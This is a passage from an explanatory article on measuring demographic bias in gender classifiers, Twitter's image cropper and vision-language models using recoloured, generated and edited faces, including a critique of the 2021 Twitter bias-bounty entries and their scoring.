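| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the portraits but accounted for over 60% of each classifier's mistakes.

The Nordic portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, so the researchers repeated the comparison within South Africa, whose parliament had good pictures and members of many skin tones. The classifiers still misclassified 24% to 36% of the darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned women. The South African group included only about 27 lighter-skinned women, but picture quality is clearly not the main explanation for the gap.

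The South African check still compares different people, who may also differ in hair length, make-up and face shape. Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledged that "darker skin alone may not be fully responsible for misclassification". An engineer deciding which pictures to add to the training data needs to know the cause, though it hardly matters to a woman whom the software misclassifies as a man.

Face++ did equally well on darker-skinned and lighter-skinned men, which would be surprising if dark skin simply made faces harder to classify. Its errors look more like the result of a bias towards the label "male", which would cause it to mislabel some women but not men. Dark skin could produce such a bias, but so could short hair or a lack of make-up. Microsoft's and IBM's classifiers did worse on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men, so a bias towards "male" can't fully explain their errors.

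### Recolouring photographs of real people

In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018), Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues at IBM changed the skin colour in real portraits to test the August 2018 version of the company's classifier, Watson. The original portraits had restrictive terms of use, so they assembled a close copy of the set, with 1,204 faces from the same six countries. Watson gave each face a score from 0 (female) to 1 (male), with a cut-off of 0.5. It correctly classified 82.5% of the dark-skinned women and at least 98.5% of each other group.

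A computer can store a picture as one channel for brightness and two for colour. The team found that light and dark skin in these portraits differed almost entirely in brightness, and used two methods to change it. The simpler method finds the most common brightness among the skin pixels and shifts it by a fixed amount. The formula in the paper does not limit the shift to skin, so hair and background may have become lighter too. The other method, optimal transport, makes the whole spread of skin brightness match another person's while changing the picture as little as possible. Its results looked more natural, but it took up to a minute per picture, so the team tried fewer new skin tones.

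| Edit | Method | Scores that moved by 0.1 or less | Average change (95% confidence interval) | Labels that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark-skinned women, lightened | Fixed shift | 86.6% | −0.013 to 0.015 | 5 of 212 became right |
| Dark-skinned women, lightened | Optimal transport | 76.6% | −0.071 to −0.003 | 9 of 212 became right |
| Light-skinned women, darkened | Fixed shift | 96.3% | −0.010 to 0.001 | 0 of 296 became wrong |
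| Light-skinned women, darkened | Optimal transport | 92.1% | −0.035 to 0.016 | 2 of 296 became wrong |

Muthukumar and colleagues concluded that skin type alone has a minimal effect on classification. Their results are good evidence that skin colour was not the main cause of Watson's errors, but "minimal" understates the effect. With the more realistic method, lightening dark-skinned women moved their scores slightly towards "female", and the confidence interval excludes zero. Lightening also corrected nine of 212 labels. Watson had misclassified only about 35 of these women before the edit, so this was roughly a quarter of its mistakes. The net gain may be smaller, because the paper does not report how many women Watson classified correctly before the edit and incorrectly after it.

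A small change in score can also result from a large effect. Most neural classifiers add up evidence and then compress the total into the range from 0 to 1. Evidence that raises a borderline face from 0.50 to 0.73 would raise a face at 0.98 only to 0.99. Nearly all the light-skinned women started with scores close to 0, so even a substantial effect from darker skin might hardly have changed their scores.

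The team then looked at hair. Watson correctly classified 92% of dark-skinned women with long hair but only 75% of those with short hair. For light-skinned women, the figures were 99.5% and 90%. Short hair was more common among the dark-skinned women, at 72% against 46%. If both groups had had the light-skinned women's mix of hair lengths, the gap between them would have shrunk from about 15 points to 11. This is a rough estimate because the percentages do not quite match the overall accuracies in the same paper. Hair length was therefore a confounder in *Gender Shades* but accounts for only part of the gap.

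Cropping the pictures to remove the hair did not close the gap either. New classifiers that were given only the face, and were built partly on Watson's measurements of faces, were 66% accurate for dark-skinned women and 81% accurate for light-skinned women. A gap can therefore arise without any information about hair, but Watson may still have used hair, because it always received the full picture.

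To look for another explanation, Muthukumar and colleagues searched for the smallest parts of a picture that were enough to produce the label. For women these were mainly the lips, eyes and cheeks, often with visible make-up, and for men the nose and forehead. They suggest that a classifier trained mostly on women of European descent, many of them celebrities in make-up, does worse on women whose lips and cheekbones have a different shape. This is plausible but much less certain than the recolouring result, because the search used a separate network that the team had trained itself, and nobody tested whether changing a misclassified woman's lips or cheeks would change the label.

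### Generating faces that differ in one attribute

Muthukumar and colleagues could not find a convincing way to change only a person's hairstyle in a photograph. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem by using realistic generated faces of people who do not exist.

Their generator, StyleGAN2, turns a long list of numbers into a face, and a small change to the numbers produces a slightly different face. The researchers generated 5,000 random faces and paid people to rate them for gender, skin colour, hair length, age, facial hair, make-up and smiling. For each attribute, they then fitted a linear model that predicted the ratings from the numbers. Moving a face's numbers in the direction given by the model should change that attribute, for example by darkening the skin or lengthening the hair.

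Such a direction often changes several things at once, a problem called entanglement. If short-haired people in the examples are mostly men, the direction that shortens hair will also tend to make a face more masculine. Similarly, a "skin tone" direction could change hair, age or expression, which would then be confounders.

Balakrishnan and colleagues corrected the directions by removing the overlap between them. Suppose one step in the skin direction also moves the face 0.6 of a step in the hair direction. Subtracting 0.6 of a hair step from every skin step should leave the hair as it was. If s and h are the two directions, each of length 1, the corrected skin direction is

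s − (s · h)h,

where s · h measures the overlap. Before the correction, shortening a woman's hair made her look more like a man, and afterwards it mostly did not. The skin direction barely needed correcting, because it overlapped little with the others. The method can remove only overlaps with attributes that somebody has rated, and only as far as the linear models describe them well.

The researchers made eight faces from each of 1,000 starting points, one for each combination of light or dark skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance. The HP webcam test used an incomplete version of this crossed design, with two features instead of three.

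### Checking and adjusting for what had changed

Human raters then judged all 8,000 faces. Five people rated each picture on each of the seven attributes and on how fake it looked. Together with the ratings of the first 5,000 faces, this came to about 520,000 ratings. At 1.2 cents each, they cost roughly $6,200, and the work took about ten hours.

The researchers used the raters' view of each face as the correct label, even when it differed from what the generator was meant to produce. In one set, the generator was meant to produce a woman, but the raters saw a man. If the researchers had used the intended gender as the label, they would have counted a classifier that answered "male" as wrong. They also discarded faces that looked fake or fell between the categories, and later those of children and teenagers, which left 5,335 faces.

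The ratings also let them adjust for remaining differences, for example if the darkened faces also looked a little older. The researchers used a logistic regression, which in this case has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β₁₇x₁₇,

where p is the chance that the classifier gets a face wrong, and each x is 1 if the face has a certain feature, such as dark skin or a beard, and 0 if not. Each β estimates how much its feature raises or lowers the odds of a mistake when the other rated features stay the same. The estimate has a causal meaning only if the equation fits reasonably well, no important feature is missing, and none of the other features is itself a result of the one under test.

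### Two answers about the same classifiers

The researchers tested two classifiers they had trained themselves, because commercial products can change without notice. On ordinary portraits of members of parliament, both classifiers did much worse on dark-skinned women, as the commercial products had. On the generated faces, skin colour had a negligible effect on errors. Facial hair, gender, make-up, hair length and age all affected the error rate, and women with short hair were especially likely to be misclassified.

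Results from the portraits suggest adding more dark-skinned women to the training data, while those from the generated faces suggest adding short-haired women and long-haired men of all races. Balakrishnan and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to hair, since almost no light-skinned women in the portraits had short hair.

The researchers have strong evidence that skin colour matters less than the portraits suggest, but there are reasons to doubt that its effect was zero. After the ratings were complete, they noticed that the generator tended to add earrings when it turned a dark-skinned man into a woman. Earrings could have helped the classifiers recognise dark-skinned women as women and so hidden a harmful effect of dark skin. The regression could not adjust for earrings because nobody had rated them. The generator also tended to add a beard when it lengthened a man's hair, which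 may be why long hair did not seem to cause errors on men.

The regression is also weak because it gives dark skin a single β for men and women together. If dark skin shifts the classifier's output towards "male" for every face, it causes mistakes on women and prevents mistakes on men, and the two effects can cancel out. The researchers also compared errors within each group and saw no consistent pattern by skin tone, which makes a large hidden effect unlikely. But they had removed the faces whose gender looked ambiguous to raters, and a small shift would probably have mattered most for those.

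All four researchers had ties to Amazon, which sold its own face classifier, and IBM's staff had tested an IBM product. These ties are a good reason to want tests by other teams, though both papers report results that count against their main conclusions.

### Other ways of keeping an edit narrow

In *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019), Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues had already tested a smile classifier by moving generated faces along learned directions. The classifier's predictions changed when they altered age or make-up, although the mouth looked almost the same. To keep smiles out of the other directions, they learned each one from equal numbers of smiling and unsmiling faces.

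Their edits still entangled some features. The "heavy make-up" direction, for example, often changed the hair and sometimes added or removed a beard. They recognised that either the make-up or these side effects could change the classifier's score, and proposed asking people to rate what else had changed in each picture. They left that to future work and relied on their own inspection, so their results are more useful for suggesting possible biases than for establishing what causes them. Balakrishnan and colleagues collected such ratings a year later.

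Joo and Kärkkäinen (2020), in *Gender Slopes*, started from real photographs of people in 129 occupations. They trained one network to compress a face into a code with as little information as possible about gender or race, and another to rebuild the face from that code and a chosen value for gender or race. A tester can raise or lower that value gradually. Joo and Kärkkäinen also held age and smiling fixed, and pasted only the changed facial skin back into the photograph so that hair, clothes and background did not change.

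That last step is a simple and effective guard against some kinds of entanglement, but it cannot stop lip shape or make-up from changing, and it may leave a darkened face above pale hands. Joo and Kärkkäinen report no human ratings of the edited faces. Their race dial also changed colour and facial features together, so it tests the effect of perceived race more than that of skin colour.

They used the pictures to test labelling services from Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai. For each label, they measured how much its frequency changed with the dial, relative to its frequency at the neutral midpoint. IBM's "scientist" label had a slope of 0.254 for gender, so moving from a typical female setting of −1 to a typical male setting of 1 raised its frequency by about half of the midpoint rate. The Google, Amazon and IBM services used "nurse" more often as faces became more feminine. Race had less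 effect overall, and not always in the expected direction. IBM's service used "scientist" more often for faces edited to look Black, while Clarifai's used "beautiful" more often for faces edited to look white.

Newer image generators still have this problem. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) shows that StyleGAN2 adds bigger smiles and heavy make-up when it is used to make faces more feminine. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) deals with diffusion models, which build a picture by gradually removing noise. Its baseline model added facial hair to women and left visible flaws. The proposed alternative avoided the flaws by rarely making edits that were uncommon in its training data, and when it made a face more masculine, it kept the hair length but removed make-up. Such a model is of little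 use to a tester who wants images of bearded women or men in lipstick in order to separate these features.

Human checks are therefore still useful. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) used a diffusion model to change the apparent sex of people in real photographs. Annotators then judged whether the sex had changed and whether other features, such as blond or grey hair, had stayed the same.

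### Later tests of skin colour

The best correction to the early results comes from Thong and colleagues, who studied skin hue as well as lightness. Besides testing Twitter's cropper, they edited 30,000 photographs of celebrities. They converted each photograph into a generator's numbers, moved the numbers in a direction that lightened or darkened the skin, and generated the picture again. Because regenerating a photograph can alter the background or the gaze, they compared each edited picture with a regenerated version in which the skin had not been changed. Their accuracy figures give these error rates:

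| Classifier | Women: lightened / unchanged / darkened | Men: lightened / unchanged / darkened |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.2% / 0.3% / 1.2% | 9.3% / 5.2% / 2.3% |
| Microsoft | 0.1% / 0.2% / 0.9% | 7.4% / 4.2% / 2.3% |
| Clarifai | 4.0% / 4.7% / 7.0% | 19.9% / 14.1% / 7.8% |
| FairFace (research model) | 0.2% / 0.5% / 1.8% | 12.4% / 7.1% / 3.4% |

Darker skin made all four classifiers more likely to label faces male, so they made more mistakes on women and fewer on men. There had been signs of this shift in Face++'s results, and Watson's scores had moved slightly in the same direction. The two effects can cancel out in the overall error rate. With darker skin, Microsoft's error rate for women rose about fourfold, but its overall error rate fell from 1.7% to 1.4%. Changing the hue of the skin had little effect on the gender labels.

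For women, the increases were at most 2.3 percentage points, far smaller than the gaps in *Gender Shades*. But celebrities may be an easy test. If most of the women had long hair and make-up, few would have been near the classifier's cut-off, and the same change in skin colour could alter many more labels among women without those cues.

Part of the effect could also come from entanglement between skin colour and facial features. The generator's skin direction came from celebrity photographs, and if the women in them tended to have lighter skin, lightening a man's face may also have softened his features. Thong and colleagues measured lightness and hue but report no human ratings of how feminine the edited faces looked. Muthukumar and colleagues used a recolouring method that could not reshape faces, and they found a small effect in the same direction. Skin colour alone therefore probably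 affects some gender classifiers, but other features seem to account for most of the gap between the women in the original portraits.

Two members of the 2020 team extended their method to face recognition, which decides whether two pictures show the same person. Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, generated 10,200 faces and changed race as a whole instead of skin colour alone. Three research models were less accurate on Black and East Asian faces than on white ones. Raters judged the pairs about equally similar in every group, so the generator had probably not made some groups' faces harder to tell apart. The study shows that generated faces can reveal racial gaps when facial features change along with skin colour. It does not contradict the earlier finding about skin colour, because the task is different.

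This time the researchers learned the race and gender directions from another classifier's labels. The 2020 team had avoided this because any bias in the classifier could affect the faces. But people rated the finished pictures, which should have caught the obvious failures.

*Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (Hausladen, Knott and colleagues, 2024) used faces from the same project to test CLIP, which measures how well a picture matches a text. Race, gender and age all affected how strongly CLIP linked a face with words such as "friendly", and its results for Black women were often extreme. Lighting affected the results about as much as age did, and smiling affected them more. The researchers also found small differences in image brightness between the racial and gender groups, which the earlier human checks had not covered.

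Tests on generated faces still need a comparison with photographs, because *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) reports a skin-lightness effect that reversed on real photographs. Researchers have kept using the method, including in an entry to Twitter's 2021 bias contest.

### What became of the commercial classifiers

The error rates in *Gender Shades* describe products as they were in 2017. According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), a follow-up audit in 2019 found that the companies had updated their systems and greatly reduced the gaps, especially for darker-skinned women. The IBM team's figures fit this account. Watson's error rate for dark-skinned women was 17.5% in August 2018, about half what Buolamwini and Gebru had measured on a very similar set of portraits.

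Microsoft later announced in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* that its Face service would stop inferring gender, age, emotional states, smiles, facial hair, hair and make-up, because such predictions could expose people to stereotyping, discrimination or unfair denial of services. New customers lost access to these features on 21 June 2022, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to stop using them, with an exception for some accessibility tools.

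## Generated faces in Twitter's 2021 bias contest

Twitter ran a contest in 2021 that gave outsiders access to the saliency scores, which users did not have in September 2020. It shared its saliency model and cropping code again and invited anyone with an account at HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, to show harms that its own study had missed. Entries were open from 30 July to 6 August. Five winners received a total of $7,000, according to *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025).

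Entrants could submit any picture and get back a heat map, the highest saliency score and the crop. They could also run the model as often as they liked, with no risk of the company changing it during their tests, as Google had done with its Vision service. This was much more access than a black-box tester gets, but entrants couldn't tell from the heat map why an area scored high. Kucenko and colleagues cite the researcher Paola Lopez, who objected that entrants still had no real insight into the model's inner workings.

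With the score, a tester or a program can keep each edit that raises a face's score and build on it, even when the crop doesn't change. Suppose one face scores 0.70 and the face beside it 0.80. Edits that raise the first face to 0.72, 0.75 and 0.79 would all look like failures to a tester who sees only the crop.

### How the winning entry worked

Bogdan Kulynych, a PhD student at the Swiss university EPFL, took first prize with a search of this kind. ZDNet's *Could bug bounties help find biased algorithms* describes the procedure, and The Verge's *Twitter photo cropping algorithm ai bias bug bounty results* names the generator as StyleGAN2, the one Balakrishnan and colleagues had used on gender classifiers. The steps were:

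1. Generate a realistic face.
2. Run Twitter's model on it and note the highest saliency score.
3. Make slight changes to the face, looking for those that raise the score most.
4. Compare the final face with the original and describe what has changed.

The generator makes a picture of a face, G(w), from a list of numbers, w, and S(G(w)) is the highest saliency score in that picture. The search is for a small change d to w that makes S(G(w + d)) as large as possible.

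HotHardware's *Twitter Image Crop Algorithm Shows Racial, Age And Body Type Biases* reports that the score rose with lighter skin in 37% of cases, with a more stereotypically feminine face in a quarter, and with a younger face in 18%. ZDNet adds a figure of 18% for slimmer faces. It describes the largest category more broadly, as skin that became lighter, or warmer, more saturated and higher in contrast, so lightening alone may have occurred in fewer than 37% of cases.

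The Verge describes a different order, in which Kulynych first varied the faces by skin colour, femininity and slimness and then checked which versions the model preferred. That would have tested features chosen in advance. Kulynych's own summary, quoted by HotHardware, fits a search better. Kulynych wrote that the score increased through "a combination of changes" and that the face looked more feminine "as perceived by the coder". The second phrase suggests that a coder identified the change afterwards, which would have been unnecessary if Kulynych had chosen it beforehand.

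Twitter's award announcement said the entry showed how "beauty filters" could game the model, and Engadget's *Twitter's AI bounty program reveals bias toward young, pretty white people* took this to mean the filters in photo apps. Kulynych's search did not use such a filter, though its results resembled the effects of one.

### What a search for higher scores can establish

If the score goes up, the combined changes between the first picture and the last must have raised it, but the search does not show how much each change contributed.

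Suppose one step of lighter skin raises the score by 0.03, and one step of sharper highlights in the eyes raises it by 0.04. If the total size of the change is limited to one step, the score rises most when the search changes the two features in proportion to their effects, by 0.6 of a step in skin and 0.8 of a step in the highlights. The score then rises by 0.6 × 0.03 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.05. A person comparing the two faces would probably notice the skin, although the change in skin accounts for only 0.018 of that gain.

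Lighter skin could have contributed nothing. If the generator tends to lighten skin when it sharpens the eyes (an example of entanglement), the search would produce lighter faces even if skin tone had no effect on the model's output.

In another prize-winning entry, an anonymous contestant found that almost invisible pixels could change the model's preferences, Engadget reports. So a program free to alter any pixel might raise the score without changing anything a person could see. Using a face generator helps by limiting the search to pictures that look like faces, but each new face can still differ from the old one in fine texture that no coder would notice.

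To test a chosen feature, the tester instead fixes one change, such as a set amount of skin lightening, applies it to every face and averages the difference S(G(w + d)) − S(G(w)). This average measures how much the change raises or lowers the score, if at all. Kulynych's percentages measure only how often a feature changed, so a feature that changed in 37% of cases could affect the score less than one that changed in 18%.

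These percentages are also hard to interpret without the opposite counts. If the search lightened the skin in 37% of faces, that would be strong evidence that it tends to lighten skin if it darkened only 2%, but much weaker evidence if it darkened 30%. Neither ZDNet nor HotHardware gives these counts. A useful control would be to make random changes of the same size to the same faces and ask the coder about those too, since some of them would also look lighter or younger. Searching for the lowest score would also help, because coincidence would be an unlikely explanation if the faces then became darker, older and heavier.

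The coder's judgement is another weak point. A coder who knows which of two pictures scored higher, and expects the model to give higher scores to young and pretty faces, may see youth and prettiness in the higher-scoring one. The entry relied on one coder, whereas Balakrishnan and colleagues had five people rate every picture. Hiding which picture came first would have been easy, and a computer could have measured skin lightness directly.

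The news reports give percentages without the number of faces. The percentages would fit a set as small as 16 if Kulynych rounded down, because 6, 4 and 3 out of 16 are 37.5%, 25% and 18.75%, but they would also fit many larger sets. With 16 faces, the 95% confidence interval for the 37% figure would be about 18% to 61%, and the difference between the shares for lighter skin and youth would be three faces. With 100 faces, the interval would be 28% to 47%.

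The starting faces matter too, because a face that is already pale, young and slim cannot become much more so. Face generators do not produce a neutral sample. *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator* (2024) studied StyleGAN3, a later model in the same family, and found that its discriminator, the part that rates how real a face looks, was biased against some racial groups, especially Black men. If StyleGAN2 has a similar fault and produces mostly light-skinned faces, the 37% could understate how often lightening would help a more varied group.

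Twitter's own study, which used photographs of real people, supports some of the findings. It had already found preferences for women and for white faces, and the search results agreed on both. The results for youth and slimness were newer and had much less evidence to support them. A search is most useful for finding features like these, because it can reveal a preference that nobody had thought to test. The natural next step would have been to change only slimness on a new set of faces and see whether the score still rose. Testing the original and edited faces side by side in one picture would also have been useful, because Twitter's researchers had found that the model's racial preference among men reversed when they scored each photograph alone.

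Kulynych acknowledged much of this in The Next Web's *Twitter’s image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* (2021), saying that there had not been enough time for rigour and that his entry "came with plenty of limitations". He thought giving up some rigour was worthwhile, because a contest that accepts early hints can expose a harm years before anyone has proved it. That is reasonable as long as people treat the entry as a hint, but many headline writers did not.

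### The other entries

The company HALT AI came second. ZDNet's *Twitter algorithmic bias bounty challenge unveils age, language and skin tone issues* (2021) says HALT AI found that in pictures of several people, the model almost never chose someone with white hair as the most salient. The Next Web says more mildly that the cropper "sometimes" left out people with grey hair, dark skin or wheelchairs. NBC's *Twitter’s racist algorithm is also ageist, ableist and Islamaphobic, researchers find* also lists people in headscarves.

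"Almost never" is hard to interpret without a baseline, because in a group of eight even an unbiased model would pass over any given person seven times out of eight. A wheelchair user's head is also usually lower in a group photograph than the heads of people standing, and may be partly hidden. Position could therefore explain some of the result, though wheelchair users would still be missing from the preview.

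Vincenzo di Cicco, a software engineer, won the prize for the most innovative entry by showing that the model favoured emoji with lighter skin. Emoji suit paired tests unusually well because the same drawing comes in several skin colours with the same expression, pose and lighting. However, changing the skin colour also changes its contrast with the background, and a preference among small drawings is weak evidence about photographs.

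Third prize went to Roya Pakzad, who compared memes in English and Arabic script and found that the model favoured the English ones. *Language bias in an image cropping algorithm*, an entry by the GitHub user mattjdavis, tested twelve languages. The program took translations of 530 common English words, put words from two languages in one picture and recorded which word the model favoured, at least 500 times per pair of languages. The model favoured English over some languages by a wide margin, but the words also differed in width. So mattjdavis made a second set, this time of nonsense words, by adding random characters from each language until every word was at least 175 pixels wide.

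The four languages in Latin script still did best overall, so width probably doesn't explain the whole gap. But Tamil, which has its own script, also did very well, and a simple preference for Western writing would not explain that. The model may instead respond to some feature of the shapes that Latin and Tamil letters share, such as the density of strokes or the number of separate characters.

In *The Rich the Poor and the Attractive*, Anita Verő of Cambridge University tested whether the cropper favoured rich people's possessions. Verő used Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from around the world, labelled with each family's income. For each of 31 kinds of object or room, Verő joined a random picture from the poorest quarter of the photographs to one from the richest quarter. The cropper tended to pick the richer home's detergent and everyday shoes, but the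 poorer home's floors, walls and ceilings.

Verő had expected a preference for wealth throughout, and suggested that clutter, shine and logos might explain the mixed result. Poorer homes had more cluttered rooms, and richer ones had shinier objects and fuller shelves. This explanation is plausible, but Verő based it on looking at the heat maps and did not test it. Each kind of object had 300 to 411 photographs, so each quarter held roughly 75 to 100. By the same calculation as for Twitter's celebrity photographs, gaps of up to 8 or 9 points could arise from which photographs happened to be in the collection, so only the larger gaps among the 31 deserve much weight.

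### What the scoring rewarded

Entrants had to score their own entries, and the rules encouraged them to claim several types of harm. Each type carried base points, which mattjdavis and Verő both multiplied by the sum of several factors, such as the number of users affected, the likelihood of the harm and the clarity of the evidence. Verő claimed four types of harm worth 63 points, with factors adding up to 6.3, for a total of 397. The script entry's score counted one type at a time and came to 93 or 124, although that entry controlled for an obvious confounder and Verő's did not.

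Verő claimed only 1.0 for justification, the factor that rewarded a well-motivated method. Raising it to 1.25, the figure mattjdavis claimed, would have added about 16 points to Verő's total, while naming one more 20-point harm would have added 126. The judges made their own decisions, but an entrant with a week to work had more to gain from claiming another harm than from running another control. Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, objected in Tech Brew that extra points for the number of people affected discourage work on small groups such as trans people, who may suffer the worst harms.

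Tech Brew reports that Twitter had eight entries on the last evening and about 32 the next morning, and that the team had less than 48 hours to read and grade them. Twitter published the winners' code, which let others check the work, but it did not publish their scores. Kucenko and colleagues cite the Algorithmic Justice League's view that not publishing the scores was a missed chance to show how the rules worked in practice.

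### After the contest

The contest had little direct effect on the cropper. Twitter had already stopped using it for most photographs in its phone apps, and a spokesperson told ZDNet that the goal "was not to identify additional changes we need to make to our product". The company said the entries would inform its internal work and help it teach other teams.

In a review that September, two of the organisers, Kyra Yee and Irene Font Peradejordi, wrote that the biases seemed to be embedded in the saliency model and were often learned from the eye-tracking data. The data is a likely source, but tests of the finished model could not confirm this. That would require checking whether people in the eye-tracking studies looked longer at young or light-skinned faces, or retraining the model on different data.

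Kulynych told ZDNet that looking for bias "pre-supposes that the system should exist", and that companies could use such contests to make a harmful product look respectable. Twitter had already accepted a version of the first point when it decided that people should crop their own pictures.

Twitter held no second contest. Some of the organisers founded the non-profit Bias Buccaneers, whose first contest opened on 20 October 2022, according to OECD OPSI (2022). Rumman Chowdhury, who had led the Twitter team, later led another non-profit, Humane Intelligence, which began its own series of contests in 2024.

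These later contests set different tasks. Kucenko and colleagues describe how Bias Buccaneers gave entrants 15,000 generated faces and asked them to build a model that labelled skin tone, perceived gender and age, with marks for being equally accurate across groups. Entrants used the faces to build a new system rather than to test one already in use, and the survey found no published results. Humane Intelligence's first contest dealt with prompts for language models and its third with choosing sites for planting trees. In its second, entrants used altered pictures to try to fool their own detectors of extremist propaganda, which did not test how a system treats different groups of people. The US Department of Defense ran a contest on a language model in 2024, and the winner, Keith Hoodlet, found that the model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that senior officers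 were men.

Kucenko and colleagues searched for contests up to November 2024 and found that Twitter was still the only company to have run one on its own AI tool. No contest since then seems to have let outsiders read the scores of a company's image system while editing the pictures.

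## Vision-language models and race edits to real photographs

Twitter's cropper returned a crop and, during the contest, a score. A vision-language model, which takes pictures and text and produces text, can describe the person in a photograph, estimate their salary or write a story about them. A tester can still compare its answers to two versions of a picture, but first has to turn the words into something countable. The result depends on the wording of the question as well as the picture.

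Answers can also vary between runs because the model gives each possible next word a probability and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model picks the most probable word. This makes a test easier to repeat, but, as with Twitter's cropper, always picking the top option can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in results. If the model gives "doctor" a probability of 51% and "nurse" 49%, it will output "doctor" every time.

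At higher temperatures, repeated runs show how strong such a lean is, but they are a poor substitute for more photographs. Suppose the gap between two groups varies from photograph to photograph with a standard deviation of b, and from run to run with a standard deviation of r. With m photographs and k runs of each, the standard error of the average gap is

√(b²/m + r²/(mk)).

If b and r are both 10 points, running eight photographs once each gives a standard error of 5 points. Running each of them five times lowers it to 3.9, and no number of repeats brings it below 3.5. Running sixteen photographs once each also gives a standard error of 3.5.

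### Generated scenes

For *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024) used the image generator Midjourney to make PAIRS, a set of 200 pictures. Each of its 50 scenes appears four times, showing a Black man, a Black woman, a white man or a white woman. In 20 scenes the person's job is ambiguous (someone in scrubs could be a doctor or a nurse), 20 show everyday life, and 10 could be innocent or criminal, such as a person opening a window. The researchers generated variations of each scene until they had four that matched, and checked them by eye.

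The researchers asked four open models questions with two possible answers, three times per picture. They scored the two answers 1 and −1, and a refusal or any other reply 0. An unbiased model could decline to choose, or choose based on cues such as an expensive suit, as long as it treated all four people alike.

All four models linked male-dominated jobs more with men than with women. Three rated white people as higher in status, and the difference was statistically significant for two. The researchers found no significant difference by race on the crime questions, but with only ten scenes, the test could easily have missed a moderate one.

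The models' descriptions and stories about the same ten scenes looked different. All four models used words linked to crime or prison for the picture of a Black man in an orange prison jumpsuit, and none did for the white woman. In two scenes with Black subjects, one model described a gun that was not there. Another model, however, treated only the white man in a ski mask as a criminal. Each comparison uses one picture per person, so these results are better treated as leads than as measurements.

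An unbiased story is also harder to define. Fraser and Kiritchenko point out that a story about a Black character might reasonably mention discrimination, while a choice between "burglar" and "home-owner" should not depend on race.

Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023) worked on a much larger scale in *SocialCounterfactuals*. They wrote captions for 260 occupations, varying two attributes at a time from race, gender and physical characteristics such as age and body type. They then used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make each set of pictures together, with a technique that keeps most of the scene fixed while a few words of the caption change. They generated about 5.4 million pictures and kept 170,832.

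The last filter removed sets in which CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, detected too few of the intended features. In a sample of race and gender sets, the filter raised the share of pictures that fitted their captions from 90.8% to 97.5%. But it favours people who look typical of their group, so the dataset may be less informative about people who don't.

In *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals*, Howard, Fraser and colleagues (2024) used these pictures to collect over 57 million answers from five open models and GPT-4o. They scored the answers for toxic language and looked at the sets with the widest spread in scores. In the open models, a Black person's picture drew the most toxic answer in 40% to 50% of those sets, compared with the 17% expected by chance. However, the models' numerical ratings of job performance mostly showed no meaningful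 differences by race. The clear difference was by body type, with lower ratings for obese people.

### Editing only the face

Generated scenes may not resemble the photographs people upload, so *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts with 48 real photographs, eight for each of six jobs: CEO, doctor, lawyer, teacher, nurse and cook. Google's image editor Nano Banana Pro turned each photograph into ten versions, covering men and women who looked white, Black, Asian, Latino or Middle Eastern. The resulting set of 480 pictures, called FOCUS, leaves out the originals so that every picture in a comparison has been edited.

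The editing instruction, identical each time except for the target group, was to change mainly the facial skin and features, avoid caricature, and keep the background, clothes, posture, expression, lighting and approximate age. Hairstyle and accessories could also change where necessary to fit the new face, so "face-only" is a little too strong a description of the edits, and hair in particular mattered a good deal in the tests of gender classifiers.

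The researchers ran several checks:

- Pixels inside the face changed about six times as much as those outside it.
- GPT-4o, looking at a subset, named the intended race in 97.9% of pictures and the intended gender in all of them.
- Another automated check found that 12.1% of the pictures had a different expression from most versions of the same photograph. Removing these hardly changed how the groups ranked on the question most likely to depend on a smile.

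They also worried about edits that put a man's face on a woman's body, or the reverse, so they separated the pictures whose edited gender matched the original person's from those where it did not. The gap between men and women in guessed salary was 0.129 overall (about 13%, by the study's definition), 0.112 in the matched pictures and 0.148 in the mismatched ones. The gaps in guessed education, in the same order, were 0.104, 0.091 and 0.121.

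This suggests that mismatch adds to the gap but does not create it. However, a matched man can only come from a photograph of a man, and a matched woman from a photograph of a woman, so the check again compares different people in different clothes and rooms. The study gives no similar breakdown for race, where an edited face might sit above hands of another colour.

| | PAIRS | SocialCounterfactuals | FOCUS |
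|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 200, generated | 170,832, generated | 480, edited from photographs |
| Matched sets | 50 | 13,824 | 48 |
| Groups | Black and white, men and women | Six races, two genders, five physical characteristics | Five races, two genders |
| Controls best | Ambiguity: the scene fits either answer | Chance: thousands of sets | Clothes, body and background |
| Main weakness | Few scenes, small differences between versions | Generator's habits, filter that favours typical looks | Few photographs, possible clash of face and body |

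Besides their size or choice of scene, the two generated sets have the advantage over FOCUS that the generator draws the whole person, so the face, neck and hands are more likely to match.

### Three tasks, three different pictures of bias

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-VL-Plus, Llama 3.2 90B and DeepSeek-VL2, though not every model appears in every result. In the first task, the model compared two versions of one photograph and chose who seemed to earn more, who seemed better educated, or whom it would feel more comfortable asking for directions. Each photograph gave 45 pairs, for 2,160 per question.

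The study reports how far each pair of groups was from an even split. Adding 50% to the average gives the share of choices that went to the favoured group:

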